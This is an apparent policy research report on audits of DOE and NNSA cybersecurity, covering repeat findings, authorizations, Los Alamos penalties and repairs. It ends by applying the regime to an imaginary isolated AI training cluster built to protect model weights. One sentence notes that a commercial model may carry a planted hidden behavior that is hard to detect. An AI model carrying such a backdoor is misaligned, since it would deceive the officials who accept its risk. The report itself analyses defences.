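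The DOE Office of Inspector General released only a covering memorandum and a short summary, so readers can't tell how many sites the auditors tested or how they rated them. The office also withheld the previous year's management letter, *The Department of Energy’s Unclassified Cybersecurity Program for Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), but published a full evaluation six months later. No full evaluation seems to have followed the March 2026 letter.

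| Fiscal year | Published | Locations tested | Earlier recommendations closed | New recommendations | Open at year-end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | May 2024 | 28 | 45 of 73 (62%) | 39 | 67 |
| 2024 | August 2025 | 29 | 19 of 63 (30%) | 79 | 120 |
| 2025 | March 2026, summary only | Not public | Not public | 73, some of them for repeat findings | Not public |

The 123 recommendations often cited for fiscal 2024 consist of 79 new ones and 44 left over from earlier years, although the Department of Energy (DOE) Office of Inspector General describes all 123 as "made during fiscal year 2024". DOE closed three of the new ones before the year ended, which left 120 open.

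The 73 recommendations for 2025 aren't directly comparable with either number, because some belong to repeat findings and the auditors left out three old findings that they track elsewhere. The drop from 123 to 73 therefore doesn't show that the department had become more secure.

The rise from 39 new recommendations to 79 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the total depends partly on what the auditors chose to examine. The 79 include recommendations from separate audits, such as one on ransomware. The auditors also picked systems by judgment and warned that the results may not represent the whole department. The share of old recommendations that DOE closed has varied widely, from 77% in fiscal 2021 to 38%, 62% and then 30%. The latest fall may be partly because three sites asked the auditors not to retest their unfinished repairs.

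At one location in fiscal 2023, auditors found over 510 vulnerabilities from missing patches and updates on 10 of the 15 servers they tested. A year later, they found 660 on 17 of 18 servers there. The location had got worse, or at least no better, after auditors told its managers about the problem.

Much of the detail in audit findings is withheld from the public, even for unclassified systems. In 2008, a year before its report on the classified network at Los Alamos, GAO audited the laboratory's unclassified network. It made 11 recommendations publicly and 41 in a restricted report.

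### Authorizations on paper

Unclassified systems also need authority to operate, and several of the fiscal 2024 findings concern that requirement. At one site, the Department of Energy (DOE) Office of Inspector General found a system last authorized in 2014, although the site was supposed to renew the authorization every three years. The site started a renewal in fiscal 2017 but never finished it, partly because it had decided to retire the system. The system was still running, and many of its weaknesses had not been addressed. DOE's 2024 order allows an extension of up to a year for a system awaiting disposal, but this system had been waiting for about seven years.

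Another site had tested only 18% of the controls on a system with a high security rating, and the authorizing official had not approved the test plan beforehand. Los Alamos had tested a similar share, 16%, in 2012, but there the official had agreed to the limited testing. A third site had not assessed one of its systems since 2019, and one security plan had not been updated since 2017.

At another site, an application could not enforce all the password rules. Staff told the auditors that the authorizing official knew about this, but could not produce a record that the official had formally accepted the risk. The record matters because an official who knows about a weakness but hasn't signed for it can later say that somebody else was dealing with it.

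The auditors found weak separation of duties at three sites. One site had not separated the people who controlled access to a system from those who maintained the log of who had used it. Another site had given three developers access that meant they could change a live system without prior approval, and had given ten ordinary users privileged accounts that let them change an application.

Some problems came from unclear responsibility rather than technical difficulty. At one location, two organizations each thought the other was responsible for fixing vulnerabilities on certain workstations, so nobody patched them. At another, 13 of 25 sampled privileged users had not completed their yearly specialized training but still had working accounts, and the cybersecurity team had no authority to disable those accounts.

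Many systems also ran under outdated rules. NIST published the fifth revision of its catalog of security controls in September 2020 and withdrew the fourth a year later. Auditors checked this at six sites, and at four of them, 82 of 101 systems still used the fourth revision. At least 57 of the 82 processed controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive material below the classified levels. Officials blamed limited resources, weaknesses they considered more urgent, and other improvements already under way.

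In its fiscal 2023 evaluation, the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General found that one location's inventory omitted 310 servers. A related audit of five locations found 227 cloud-based systems, of which the department had known about 103. Two of the five locations used cloud systems without appropriate approval, so no one with the authority to accept the risk of those systems had done so.

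### How six sites scored

For fiscal 2024, KPMG also graded six sites on 37 standard questions, using the five-level scale where level 4 counts as effective. The Inspector General published the grades without the sites' names. Of the 222 grades, 52 (23%) were level 4 or higher.

Five of the six sites were effective at requiring administrators to use phishing-resistant login, and four kept a good inventory of their systems. None was effective at assessing and authorizing systems, managing privileged accounts with separation of duties, or preventing data theft. None reached the fourth level on any question about contingency planning.

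A site can buy and install login technology once. The other tasks need people to keep checking one another's work, and an authorizing official depends most on those tasks. However, the pattern comes from only six sites, and readers don't know whether any of them was a weapons laboratory.

A single site's grades could also vary widely. One site received the top grade for managing the security risks of its systems and the bottom grade for its hardware inventory. It is hard to see how a site could manage the risks of machines it had not listed, so the top grade may reflect good procedures more than good results.

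### GAO's review of NNSA

GAO's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2022) scored NNSA and its contractors on six practices that prepare an organization to manage cybersecurity risk. The audit lasted from March 2020 to September 2022 and covered NNSA's eight sites: the three weapons laboratories, four production and test sites, and NNSA's operations at Savannah River. Seven contractors ran these sites.

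NNSA divides its technology into three environments. Ordinary IT includes office computers, cloud services and the supercomputers that simulate weapons. Operational technology is equipment that controls physical processes, such as factory machines, test equipment and building controls. The third environment is the electronics inside the weapons. GAO scored the contractors only on ordinary IT because NNSA had not finished writing the contractors' guidance for the other two.

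| Practice | NNSA, ordinary IT | Contractors that fully met it, ordinary IT | NNSA, factory and building equipment | NNSA, weapon electronics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assign roles and responsibilities | Full | 2 of 7 | Not full | Full |
| Keep a risk management strategy | Full | 4 of 7 | Not full | No action yet |
| Keep policies and plans up to date | Partial | 7 of 7 | Some steps | Some steps |
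| Assess risks across the organization | Full | 7 of 7 | Some steps | First steps |
| List controls that systems can share | Full | 7 of 7 | Not full | Some steps |
| Keep a strategy for continuous monitoring | Partial | 0 of 7 | Not full | Drafting |

In ordinary IT, NNSA fully met four of the six practices. All seven contractors fully met three, but not all of these were among NNSA's four. For instance, the contractors had all kept their policies and plans current, while NNSA had not updated its main cybersecurity directive, SD 205.1, since 2017.

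NNSA's rules require a review of such directives every three years. Officials first expected to issue the new version by December 2020, then postponed it three times, to mid-2021, December 2021, and June 2022. By May 2022 they had a draft but no date for issuing it. They blamed the delays on a long internal approval process and turnover among the people who had to approve it.

GAO found that the draft, too, lacked deadlines for NNSA and its contractors to review their risk and monitoring strategies, so finishing the draft would not have fixed the omission.

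Neither NNSA nor its sites had a complete strategy for continuous monitoring. NNSA's strategy mostly covered individual systems and lacked four of NIST's seven elements, including how to assess controls on an ongoing basis and who should receive security reports. This gap is serious because authorizations increasingly depend on monitoring. Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia each met more than half of the elements. The Kansas City and Nevada sites met far fewer, and told GAO that their status reports and other documents together amounted to a strategy. GAO disagreed because a record of what a site monitors doesn't specify what its staff should monitor or how often.

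The plans at all three weapons laboratories also did not identify the duties of the authorizing official's designated representative, who does much of the official's daily work of managing risk. A laboratory employee who found a problem while the official was away might not have known from the plan who could decide how to respond.

GAO's auditors arrived at these scores by comparing documents with a list of required elements and interviewing officials. They did not test whether anyone could break into a computer. Monitoring may also have taken place even where a strategy was missing. The review therefore provides fairly strong evidence about management but very little about the security of any computer.

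### Factory equipment and weapon electronics

NNSA was much further behind with operational technology. Officials estimated that the sites had more than 200,000 unique pieces of this equipment, about 46,000 of them in Kansas City. Many of these systems lack features that office computers have, such as passwords, encryption and error logs, and engineers rather than IT staff often run them. NNSA managed them under a program written for ordinary IT, and its officials admitted to GAO that this approach had weaknesses.

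NNSA had started an initiative in 2018 to deal with the problem. Three years later, officials still described it as in its "inception" phase. They had no overall plan and had not written the business case that normally supports a funding request, though they hoped GAO's review would help them get money. But they had surveyed the sites to identify their most important equipment, trained staff and written a guidebook.

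This equipment can affect supercomputers. A machine with thousands of nodes needs a great deal of cooling, and the controls for the cooling plant may be outside the computer's authorization boundary. An attack on those controls would be unlikely to reveal a weapon design, but it could interrupt the computer's work.

Weapon electronics were in better shape, partly because the weapons then in the arsenal contained relatively little digital technology. NNSA began a program for these electronics in 2019 with money from existing budgets, and its 2023 budget requested $48.9 million for a wider effort against sabotage of weapons and the equipment that makes and tests them. NNSA had planned to implement the NIST framework for weapon electronics by March 2022 but now expected to need until 2024, which it blamed on trouble with hiring. It also had no risk strategy specific to weapon electronics. Officials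 argued that existing orders and directives served this purpose, but GAO found that these omitted elements such as how to assess and respond to risks.

### Who watches the subcontractors

NNSA relies on its contractors to make sure that thousands of subcontractors protect their computers. Directive SD 205.1, which is included in every contract, requires the contractors to do this. But representatives of three of the seven contractors, at Los Alamos, Kansas City and Nevada, told GAO they had no contractual duty to monitor how subcontractors carried out cybersecurity measures.

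Los Alamos asked subcontractors for security plans and held follow-up interviews, giving priority to those with access to classified networks or sensitive information. It said it lacked the resources to check them all. Nevada said it had no need to monitor subcontractors because they did their sensitive work on the site's own systems, but it gave GAO no document showing that NNSA had accepted this approach. Kansas City said its budget was tight and it preferred to spend the money on NNSA's systems. Sandia and the contractor for Pantex and Y-12 either monitored subcontractors often or were setting up a process to do so, and Livermore generally checked them once a year.

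Nevada's argument is partly sound, because a subcontractor who never takes data off site can't lose it from a badly protected office. But working on site does little to stop a subcontractor's employees from stealing data, as one did at Los Alamos.

GAO cited media reports of a May 2021 ransomware attack on Sol Oriens, a subcontractor to one of NNSA's contractors. The attackers published invoices for NNSA contracts and descriptions of research projects. The company said it had no indication that the attack involved classified information.

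NNSA could have used the contractors' yearly grades to enforce the duty. An official told GAO in 2021 that NNSA would start doing so immediately, but by January 2022 the office responsible could not say whether it had. NNSA agreed with all nine of GAO's recommendations, and GAO had closed three of them by the second half of 2024.

### What carries over to classified systems

In July 2025, attackers exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint, a program for sharing documents, and got into systems at NNSA. DOE said the attack had affected a very small number of its systems, and press reports mentioned no known loss of classified information. Those accounts were early and came partly from the organization that had been attacked. But limited damage to classified work is plausible, because the attackers came in through servers reachable over the internet and could not have reached an isolated weapons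 network that way.

Several of the weaknesses auditors found in unclassified systems would pose much less risk on a network isolated from the internet. In fiscal 2024, the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General found firewalls with unnecessarily permissive rules at four locations, including 66 such rules at one site, and applications that accepted malicious input at three locations. On an isolated network, these faults could still help an employee steal data, but outsiders could no longer exploit them over the internet. Unapproved cloud services would have no direct equivalent on such a network.

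Other weaknesses would remain, and auditors have found close relatives of them on classified systems:

| Weakness | Unclassified systems, fiscal 2023 or 2024 | Classified systems, earlier audits |
|---|---|---|
| Too little testing | 18% of controls on one high-rated system | About 16% on moderate-risk systems at Los Alamos, 2012 |
| One person with conflicting duties | Problems at three sites | 31 of 56 systems, 2008 |
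| Machines missing from records | 310 servers at one site | Ten servers on one system, 2008 |
| Outdated rules | 82 of 101 systems at four sites | 18 systems reauthorized at one site, 2008 |
| No contingency plan | One of DOE's most valuable systems | 46 of 65 systems, 2008 |

The similar findings suggest that weaknesses in classified and unclassified systems share some causes. They don't show that the classified systems still have these weaknesses, or how common the weaknesses are. Most of the paired findings are more than a decade apart, auditors chose many of the systems because they expected problems, and some of the unclassified systems were at sites that do no weapons work.

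Policy is the clearest shared cause of weaknesses in classified and unclassified systems. The same NNSA directive governs both, so security suffers in both when it is years out of date. The Inspector General reported in November 2023 that various DOE contractors were still measuring their systems against outdated requirements, much as classified sites had in 2008. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *The Department of Energy's Cybersecurity and Information Technology Governance Program* (2026) might best explain why, but the office withheld the audit and published only highlights. DOE accepted all 11 of the audit's recommendations, according to Executive Gov.

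Staffing is probably another. An outside study that GAO cited in 2022 found signs that NNSA's information office might be severely understaffed. *Oversight of nuclear material security cut back due to civil service reductions* (Newhouse, 2026) reported on October 20 that, according to GAO, NNSA had lost more staff than it had gained through recent hiring. The cutback in the headline concerned nuclear material, and officials who authorize computers may not have left at the same rate. A short-staffed laboratory may also protect its classified work first, as Los Alamos did when it chose which subcontractors to check. If so, the unclassified findings would make the classified systems look worse than they are.

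Both kinds of network also contain other companies' hardware and software. James Wolff, NNSA's chief information officer, complained at a conference that suppliers sometimes let customers learn of a breach from the news, according to FedScoop's *Nuclear agency’s top IT official*. He also said that a small firm had recently found an "incredible risk" that earlier checks of a systems supplier had missed, and that NNSA was dropping the supplier. He did not say whether its products were on classified networks. Isolating a network would make it harder for a corrupted product to send data out, but would not stop the product from damaging files or weakening access controls.

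Patching could be worse on an isolated network. An internet-connected computer can download a patch within hours, but an administrator has to bring it into a classified network by an approved route, which takes time and gives busy people a reason to wait. Waiting may be reasonable, since fewer people can exploit an unpatched flaw on an isolated network. But when auditors scanned Los Alamos's classified systems in 2012, they found that the laboratory had seldom recorded its delays as deliberate choices.

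## Whether the weaknesses were repaired and stayed repaired

An audit improves security only if somebody repairs the weaknesses it finds and the repairs last. The best public evidence of whether this happens comes from Los Alamos after the 2006 theft. DOE penalized the laboratory's contractors and ordered repairs by a fixed date, and outside auditors examined its classified systems twice in the following years.

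### Penalties and the 2007 order

Under Part 824 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, DOE can impose civil penalties on contractors for past breaches of classified information security. Section 824.4(b) also allows the Secretary of Energy to issue a compliance order, which directs the contractor to correct the deficiencies that contributed to the violation.

DOE used both after the theft. According to GAO, investigators concluded that management deficiencies at both laboratory contractors were a central cause. The scanning project had started under the University of California and continued under its successor, Los Alamos National Security, and DOE assessed civil penalties against both contractors. GAO does not give the amounts.

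In July 2007, the Secretary ordered Los Alamos National Security to complete 14 actions by December 2008. They included:

- changing a culture in which employees did not protect classified information and managers did not lead them in doing so
- carrying out a single corrective action plan for all the security problems identified so far
- fully implementing all of NNSA's cybersecurity requirements
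- reauthorizing every classified computer system, and authorizing every unclassified one

The contractor faced a penalty of up to $100,000 per violation per day if it failed to comply, or up to $3 million for a single violation lasting 30 days. In October 2026, NNSA proposed a $196,350 penalty against the operator of the Special Technologies Laboratory, which is less than the contractor's maximum penalty for two days of one violation.

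In January 2009, NNSA's field office at Los Alamos formally confirmed that the laboratory had completed all 14 actions on time, and DOE imposed no further penalties. GAO was testing the classified network during the same months and still found significant weaknesses.

The field office and GAO could both have been right. The Secretary had ordered a list of actions, and the laboratory could complete them without removing every vulnerability. For example, the single corrective action plan covered problems already known in 2007 and did not have to cover the 104 weaknesses that the laboratory's testers later found in five systems. GAO also had no comparable test from 2007, so its results don't show whether, or how much, the network had become safer since the theft.

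One of the 14 actions is harder to reconcile with GAO's results. The laboratory was supposed to have fully implemented NNSA's requirements, yet GAO found that it did not always follow NNSA's encryption policy and gave users more access than their jobs required. The laboratory may have stopped meeting some requirements after January 2009, or NNSA may have approved exceptions, but GAO mentions neither. More likely, the field office checked whether the laboratory had adopted the requirements, while GAO checked whether the machines met them.

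The timetable may have made this worse. The laboratory had about 17 months to reauthorize all its classified systems, and NNSA did not issue guidance on DOE's new manual for those systems until May 2008, seven months before the deadline. It is also much easier to penalize a contractor for missing a date than for leaving some of the threats out of a risk assessment it finished on time.

Once the laboratory had complied with the order, DOE could also no longer impose daily penalties under it. DOE and NNSA officials told GAO that they doubted whether the laboratory could sustain its improvements. Laboratory officials replied that they had built a solid foundation, which the contractor's assurance system and NNSA's yearly performance evaluations would preserve, but GAO found weaknesses in both the system and the evaluations.

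### Money and federal staff

GAO broke down the $433 million (in 2009 dollars) that Los Alamos spent on its classified network over fiscal years 2001 to 2008:

| Purpose | Millions of dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supercomputing | 322 | 74% |
| Extending the network across the site | 48 | 11% |
| Core cybersecurity | 45 | 10% |
| Special initiatives | 19 | 4% |

One supercomputer, Roadrunner, cost about $98 million, more than twice what the laboratory spent on core security in eight years. This comparison may overstate how neglected security was, because the cost of protecting a supercomputer need not be a fixed share of its price. The core security figure also leaves out work such as self-assessments and corrective action planning, because the laboratory could not separate its spending on these for classified systems from that for unclassified ones. The laboratory also extended the network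 partly to reduce its use of disks and other removable media. If the extension counts as security, security's share of spending rises to about a fifth.

The laboratory's budget requests are better evidence of a shortage. For its classified and unclassified cybersecurity together, it requested more than $17 million in fiscal 2007 and received $15 million. In fiscal 2008, the main year for carrying out the Secretary's order, it requested $27 million and one part of the department gave it $18 million, while another part was threatening the contractor with daily penalties.

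Los Alamos warned that the funding shortfall would affect several areas, including patch management, two-factor login and the ability to investigate incidents. The request may have overstated the need, since any laboratory has a reason to ask for more than it expects to get. Auditors later found problems with passwords and missing patches, which fits the warning but does not prove that more money would have prevented them.

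The directors of all three weapons laboratories had given a broader warning on September 27, 2006, when they wrote to the NNSA Administrator that proposed cuts to the cybersecurity budget would create an unacceptable level of risk. Police found the stolen documents in Los Alamos 20 days later. The measures that would have stopped the employee from copying files, such as locking the racks, were cheap, so the theft is not good evidence for the directors' warning about the budget.

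In 2007, DOE's independent inspectors reported that NNSA had underfunded cybersecurity at Los Alamos because it had no formal, risk-based process for dividing the money among its sites. NNSA's chief information officer told GAO that funding decisions reflected available resources and evaluations of risk at individual sites and across the weapons complex. Officials could have considered risk without a formal process, but the lack of one makes it difficult for an outsider to check why $18 million was enough for Los Alamos and $27 million was too much.

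The federal government had also assigned very few people to oversee the contractor. In February 2009, the field office had the equivalent of two full-time employees overseeing cybersecurity, up from 1.5 in 2006. They had to survey the laboratory every year through document reviews, performance tests and direct observation. At 1,800 hours a year each, they had less than an hour for each of the more than 3,900 computers and devices on the classified network, even if they ignored the unclassified one. Nobody would inspect every device, but with so little time they had to take a lot on trust.

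NNSA officials thought the field office needed four people, but its manager thought two were enough, though the office had never done a comprehensive staffing review. NNSA later did one at GAO's request, and GAO reports that the review found a need for more staff. In response, NNSA funded three support contractors. They can read security plans and visit secured rooms, but they cannot accept a system's residual risk.

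### How GAO closed its 2009 recommendations

GAO has closed all 14 of its public recommendations from 2009 as implemented. It verified five in fiscal 2012 and six in fiscal 2014, and its notes on the other three give no year. The six from fiscal 2014 dealt with marking files, keeping an inventory of them, training, security plans, testing and contingency plans. Fiscal 2014 began in October 2013, so GAO took at least four years to confirm these repairs.

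Closure by an outside auditor is much stronger evidence of repair than a contractor's report that it has finished. But GAO had asked the laboratory to "develop and maintain" an inventory of the files on its classified network, and it closed the recommendation after verifying that the laboratory had implemented a policy to inventory them. It closed the recommendation on central management after verifying that the laboratory had "taken steps" in that direction. GAO's short notes do not describe new technical tests like those of 2008 and 2009, and they do not cover the 21 recommendations in its classified report.

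The Inspector General's audit of Los Alamos, which began in January 2012, found that the laboratory had closed its data ports and separated its security staff's duties but had reauthorized some systems after testing only 16% of the required controls. GAO closed its own recommendation on testing only after that audit's fieldwork had ended, so the two sets of auditors do not contradict each other. No published test results show whether the laboratory kept up its improved testing after GAO closed the recommendation.

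The way the government ordered repairs seems to have affected whether the laboratory secured its data ports. An order to secure them followed the 1999 leak, but by 2006 it had still not become written policy and many ports were usable. The 2007 order had a deadline and a daily penalty, and auditors later checked the ports. This time the laboratory closed them. A new contractor and a public scandal probably helped too.

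### The delayed directive

GAO's nine recommendations from 2022 concern NNSA's management of cybersecurity risk more than the settings of particular machines. Six of them depended at least partly on one document, the revised Supplemental Directive 205.1:

| What GAO recommended | What NNSA did | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Finish the revised directive and review it every three years | Issued it in September 2024 | Probably closed |
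| Complete the strategies for continuous monitoring | Relied on the directive | Probably closed |
| Assign all risk management roles | Relied on the directive | Probably closed |
| Have contractors maintain complete risk strategies | Relied on the directive | Probably closed |
| Work out what factory and building equipment needs | Wrote a business case in February 2024 | Closed |
| Write a risk strategy for weapon electronics | Wrote one in September 2023 | Closed |
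| Remind contractors to monitor subcontractors | Issued guidance in December 2022 and relied on the directive | Probably closed |
| Include this monitoring in contractors' yearly evaluations | Issued guidance in December 2022 | Closed |
| Require third-party checks of contractors and subcontractors | Relied on the directive | Probably closed |

NNSA drafted the new directive after the Institute for Defense Analyses, an outside research organization, reviewed the agency's compliance with federal requirements, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA plans to finalize new cybersecurity directive in April, agency tells GAO*. NNSA had already missed several dates when it promised GAO the final version by April 30, 2023. In May 2023, GAO learned that NNSA had moved the date to October and that officials were not confident of meeting that date either. In January 2024, NNSA postponed the directive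 again, to December 29, 2024, because revising it and getting it approved was more complicated than expected. This delay, like the earlier ones, held up all six recommendations.

The new edition, SD 205.1A, is dated September 24, 2024. NNSA met its last deadline by three months, but more than seven years had passed since the previous edition, and its own rules called for a review every three years. The Department of Energy then replaced the old edition with the new one in the Los Alamos contract (Department of Energy 2025). NNSA still listed the 2017 edition as current in September 2025, but the contract shows that this listing was out of date. The first changes to SD 205.1A followed on April 3, 2025, and a contract modification added them on July 17, 2025 (Department of Energy 2026), a delay of 105 days compared with the years NNSA took to write the directive.

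It is less clear when GAO accepted the work. The Department of Energy's *GAO-IG Act Required Reporting* (2025), a list of open recommendations that DOE sends to Congress, still listed all six as open on September 30, 2024, six days after the date on the new directive. GAO's web page also showed them as open in September 2025, but its latest notes on them were from January 2024. The following year's edition of the DOE report covers the recommendations that GAO considered open on October 1, 2025, and includes none from the 2022 review.

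DOE probably did not drop the review from its list just because it thought the work was finished, since the list includes many items that DOE considers complete and GAO does not. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2025), published that April, also credits DOE with "issuing a revised cybersecurity policy" but does not name it. GAO has therefore probably closed all six recommendations, but this is an inference from DOE's list.

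NNSA's directive can require its site contractors to have a strategy for continuous monitoring, but each contractor still has to write the strategy and then do the monitoring. In 2022, none of the seven contractors had a complete strategy.

### Recurring causes or steady progress

DOE and its auditors often disagree about whether a repair is finished. DOE counts a recommendation as closed when it believes it has done what was necessary, while the auditors close it when they are satisfied. They disagree, for example, about DOE's program against insider threats, which matters more than most on an isolated network. On October 1, 2025, four recommendations from GAO's 2023 review of the program were still open by GAO's count. DOE considered all four complete, three of them since November 2023.

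The same list shows a similar gap for unclassified systems. In May 2025, DOE had marked as complete at least 13 recommendations from the Inspector General's fiscal 2024 cybersecurity letter, but the Inspector General still listed them as open in October. Another recommendation, number 17, appears as both open and closed. Some of the gap is just delay, because auditors need time to check repairs. But DOE's own count includes more completed recommendations than the auditors have confirmed so far.

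DOE as a whole carries out GAO's recommendations at close to the government-wide rate. According to GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), the department had implemented 73% of the recommendations GAO made five years earlier, compared with 77% across the government. These figures cover everything from nuclear waste to oil reserves, so they are only a rough guide to cybersecurity at the weapons laboratories.

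The auditors' main complaint is that the same causes, such as poor risk assessments and outdated rules, keep recurring. More than a third of the DOE Office of Inspector General's fiscal 2025 findings on unclassified systems were repeats.

NNSA can point out that it generally agreed with GAO's 2009 and 2022 reports and has completed most or all of the resulting work. In 2009 it wanted more credit for the laboratory's recent improvements, but it also asked GAO to add a recommendation that NNSA check, 12 months after the laboratory had carried out the Secretary's order, whether the improvements had lasted. This request suggests that NNSA was not just trying to close the matter.

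NNSA also argues that it lacks the resources to fix everything and has to choose according to risk. This is reasonable in principle, but it works only if officials know how large the risks are and record which ones they accept. Auditors repeatedly found fault with the risk assessments at Los Alamos. Their scans there in 2012 found 20 serious vulnerabilities, 19 of which had no approved exception and therefore no recorded decision to accept the risk.

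Auditors can find the same type of weakness twice even if the laboratory repaired it the first time. If they find bad passwords in 2009 and again ten years later on different machines, the laboratory may have fixed the first set. Requirements also rise, so a site can fail a newer test without having become less secure. The best evidence comes from cases where auditors checked the same thing at the same place twice. Some of the patches missing at Los Alamos in 2012 had been available since 2008, and one site with unclassified servers had more vulnerabilities a year after auditors reported them. The closed data ports and separated duties at Los Alamos are evidence that some weaknesses were repaired.

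These cases are few, but they suggest that one-time fixes last longer than work that has to be repeated. A disabled port stays disabled unless somebody enables it again, and an administrator who loses a conflicting role does not get it back by accident. Patches, tests and risk assessments go out of date, so people have to keep redoing them for years after the deadline has passed and the auditors have left. An overseer checking whether repairs had lasted would do best to recheck this recurring work.

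### What known breaches can reveal

Breaches may be a more direct measure of success than audits. None of the security lapses at Los Alamos that GAO recounts involved a break-in over a network, and the attackers who got into NNSA systems in July 2025 caused no known loss of classified information. This is some evidence that isolation keeps outsiders away from the weapons networks.

It is much weaker evidence about insiders. Nobody at Los Alamos caught the 2006 theft by monitoring the computers, and without a lucky police search it might never have become known. Suppose that a theft by an insider has a 20% chance of becoming public. A laboratory that had suffered three such thefts would then still have a clean public record about half the time:

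0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51.

If better logs and file inventories raised the chance of discovery to 80%, the result would be less than 1%, and a clean record would be much stronger evidence that no thefts had occurred. The number of known incidents might rise at first, because the laboratory would catch thefts it used to miss. Comparing the number of known breaches before and after a repair can therefore make a successful repair look like a failure.

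A breach does not by itself prove that the authorization process failed, because the official may have known about the weakness and accepted it for a good reason. In 2006, however, no official had weighed the risk of the unlisted printer and scanners. For any later breach, it would help to know whether the thief used a route that the official had considered.

The public may also learn of a breach long after it happens. Staff at the Special Technologies Laboratory had mishandled classified information by March 2024, if the date in the Russian tabloid's account is correct, and NNSA proposed its penalty in October 2026. A laboratory with no known breach in the past two years may have had one that the government has not yet announced.

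## What the same regime would require of isolated AI training

The weapons laboratories isolate computers to protect weapon designs. An AI developer that trained a model on an isolated cluster would mainly want to protect the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, because anyone who copies the weights has the model. Much of the laboratories' method would also work for protecting weights, but who may legally accept the remaining risk depends on who owns the cluster and what work it does.

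### Who could accept the risk

| Where the model trains | Who could be the authorizing official | Would the weights be classified? |
|---|---|---|
| A weapons laboratory's classified system | A federal employee, normally from NNSA | Probably, if the model learns from classified data |
| A company's cluster authorized for classified work | A federal official from the agency that oversees the company's classified contracts | Probably, if the model learns from classified data or the government classifies the project |
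| A private isolated cluster that copies the rules voluntarily | No federal official, so the company appoints someone | Normally not, though nuclear weapon data could be an exception |

A company that does classified work for the government must follow the rules of the National Industrial Security Program (32 CFR Part 117). It can't approve its own classified computers. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency approves them for most military contracts, and DOE approves them for DOE contracts. To join the program, a company needs a sponsor, either a government customer or a contractor already in the program, with work that requires access to classified information. It can't join just to have a federal official check its security.

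The general rules on classification wouldn't cover most commercial models. Executive Order 13526, as issued in 2009, applies to information that the government owns, produces or controls, or that others produce for it. If a company trained a model on public data with its own money, the government would normally have no basis for classifying the weights, however dangerous the model was.

Restricted Data is the exception because the Atomic Energy Act defines it by subject, so information about the design of nuclear weapons can fall into this category whoever produces it. If a private company's model learned to produce detailed weapon designs, the government could argue that the model's weights contained Restricted Data, which the company was holding on a computer that no federal official had authorized.

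At a laboratory, the harder question is who may use the model. The laboratory can keep a document from a scientist who has no need to know its contents, but a model may repeat anything it has learned to anyone who asks. In 2009, the Los Alamos classified network could hold 15 of the Sigma categories that divide up nuclear weapon data. To give every possible combination of categories its own model, the laboratory would have to train

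2¹⁵ − 1 = 32,767 models.

It could instead train one model only on material that all its users may read, which would make the model less useful. Or it could train the model on everything and give access only to the few people who may read everything.

A model that learned only from public data would not become classified by running on a classified machine. The laboratory would probably still treat the copy on that machine as classified until somebody reviewed it, since Los Alamos protected even public information on its classified network at the Secret-Restricted Data level.

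### OpenAI's model at Los Alamos

Los Alamos already runs a commercial model on a classified supercomputer. The laboratory opened the machine, Venado, in April 2024 and used it for about a year of scientific work before moving it to a classified network. It had planned the move from the start, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado’s Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (2025).

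In January 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory agreed to install OpenAI's "o-series" models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. Microsoft was to help deploy them, and researchers at Livermore and Sandia were also to have access, according to Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025). The National Nuclear Security Administration's *NNSA's Los Alamos National Laboratory launches frontier AI models* (2025) announced that the models were running on the classified machine by August 28. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) identified the model as o3.

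Under DOE's rules, a federal official had to authorize Venado on its new network, so there is a precedent for an official accepting the risk of running a commercial model beside classified data. But it is a weak precedent for protecting weights, because OpenAI trained o3 outside the laboratory and runs it there for customers, so a thief could look for the weights there instead. The classified network mainly protects the scientists' questions and the model's answers.

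Running a finished model is also much simpler than training a new one, which needs large amounts of outside data and constant changes to the code. The official still has to judge a product that someone else built. MITRE's *SAFEAI Full Report* recommends controls from the NIST catalog for AI systems, but warns that most organizations will acquire large models with "little or no method" of determining the risks of running them. An official can have testers check the accounts, ports and patches around a model, but it is much harder to find out whether somebody has planted a hidden behavior in it.

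### Security levels for model weights

The closest thing private AI clusters have to the laboratories' rulebook began with the RAND Corporation's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which described five levels of security. Level 5 is meant to withstand the highest-priority operations of the world's most capable governments. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), published as a preliminary draft in March 2026, describes what this level would require. It envisions an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 experts with years to work and up to $1 billion to spend.

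The draft by Thiergart and colleagues is an overlay on the same NIST catalog that the weapons laboratories use. It covers only measures that need years of preparation, such as those involving buildings and chips, because the group wants developers to be able to reach Level 5 by 2028 or 2029. The acknowledgements list security executives from Anthropic and OpenAI, but the group says this doesn't imply that the executives endorse everything in the draft.

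The draft keeps many of the government's physical security rules, but the company's chief security officer or site security manager accredits the secure facility. For intelligence material, a government official would do this.

Letting operators approve their own systems would be the weakest part of this regime if it were applied to AI training. In 2015, the Inspector General found that a contractor had approved its own isolated NNSA system by relying partly on safeguards that didn't exist. An AI company would have at least as strong a reason to rate its risks as low, since its competitors would keep training models while it fixed any problems.

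### An imaginary training cluster

Suppose a company applies the federal rules to a private isolated cluster of 2,500 servers. Each server has eight accelerators, the processors that do most of the computation in AI training, so the cluster has 20,000. The company plans to train a model with one trillion weights over 90 days. At two bytes each, the weights take up 2 terabytes and would fit on a portable drive. These numbers are illustrative.

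No federal official can authorize the cluster, so the company appoints a security executive who reports to an independent committee of its board. The executive's bonus doesn't depend on when models are released, and only the committee can overrule the executive's refusal. The executive is less independent than a federal official would be, but this is much better than letting the head of training decide.

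#### The boundary

The company divides the cluster into two parts, following Thiergart and colleagues. The "weight enclave" contains every machine that reads the weights directly, whether to train the model, run it or study its internal workings. The research network around it holds the scientists' workstations and the machines for smaller experiments. Neither part is connected to the internet.

The company gives the enclave (2,300 servers) and the research network (200 servers) separate authorization boundaries and writes a connection agreement between them. Researchers change their network every day, and if the official authorized both parts as one system, each change would be a change to the system that holds the weights. Separate boundaries also fit well with the Department of Energy's goal of moving its sites toward running each application inside a perimeter of its own.

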